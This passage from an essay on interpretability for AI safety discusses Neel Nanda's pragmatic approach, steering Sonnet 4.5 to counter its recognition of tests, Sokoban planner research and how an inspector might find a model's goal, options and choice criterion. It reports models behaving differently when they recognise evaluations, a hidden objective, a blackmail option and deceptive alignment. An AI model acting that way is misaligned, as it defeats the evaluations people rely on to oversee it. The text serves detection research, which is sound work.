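Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, would probably not be troubled by the lack of a complete account. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he argues that researchers should stop aiming for a near-complete understanding of networks and instead choose methods by how well they perform on tasks that stand in for real safety problems.

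His favourite example is an earlier attempt to deal with Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of tests. The model looked perfectly aligned in Anthropic's evaluations, partly because it recognised them. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts stating that it was in a test and on prompts stating that it was talking to a real user, then used that difference to steer the model. This made the evaluations informative again, and the researchers didn't need to know how the model recognises a test.

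The experience of Nanda's team with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Nanda also describes the hope of reverse engineering a model fully enough to be sure it contains no deception as a narrow way for interpretability to be useful. Certifying that a model contains no search would require a similarly complete understanding.

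By Nanda's standard, the search for planners has a poor record so far. Detailed work on the Sokoban network uncovered an algorithm, but investigators found the hidden objective in the reward-model game by examining odd associations and training data and by asking ordinary questions. If the aim is to catch problems in the models that companies are releasing now, the effort should go into those methods.

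From tests like these, an inspector can learn how a model behaves when a known concept is stronger or weaker, but not what the model is trying to achieve, which matters most in situations nobody has thought to test. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues came to suspect that the agent favours the first route to connect, not the shortest, only by studying its weights. A probe for "short route" would not have led them there. Nobody has yet done anything comparable for a goal in a large language model, so the work is worth continuing but isn't ready to be relied on.

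### What an inspector would need to report

Knowing only that a network searches is not enough to act on. A useful report would also have to identify the search's target, the alternatives the network evaluated and the criterion it used to choose between them.

To read a planner's goal, an inspector has to find the target that governs its subgoals. The inspector could test a proposed target by changing it and checking that the subgoals change with it across many tasks. If only the current step changes, the proposed target is itself a subgoal. For a language model, the inspector would also need to know whether the target disappears when the conversation ends, since the argument about deception depends on a goal that survives updates to the model.

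The alternatives a model considers matter because a dangerous option can be informative even when the model rejects it. Among the networks in the earlier sections, only the Sokoban agent lets researchers watch competing plans fairly directly. The lens can show that "blackmail" is present, but not whether the model is considering doing it or only recognising that the situation creates an opportunity for it. Gradually strengthening the "blackmail" concept and checking whether the model's choice eventually changes would help distinguish the two.

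The planner's criterion for choosing among options is the hardest part to find, and it is the part that matters for detecting deception. As Hubinger's comparison implies, an honest model and a deceptive one may consider the same options during training and make the same choice for different reasons. An inspector could try to make the model represent that training is over, without changing anything else, and see whether it still complies. The closest existing experiment removed Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested. This changed whether the model took the scenario as real, but not whether it expected to be retrained.
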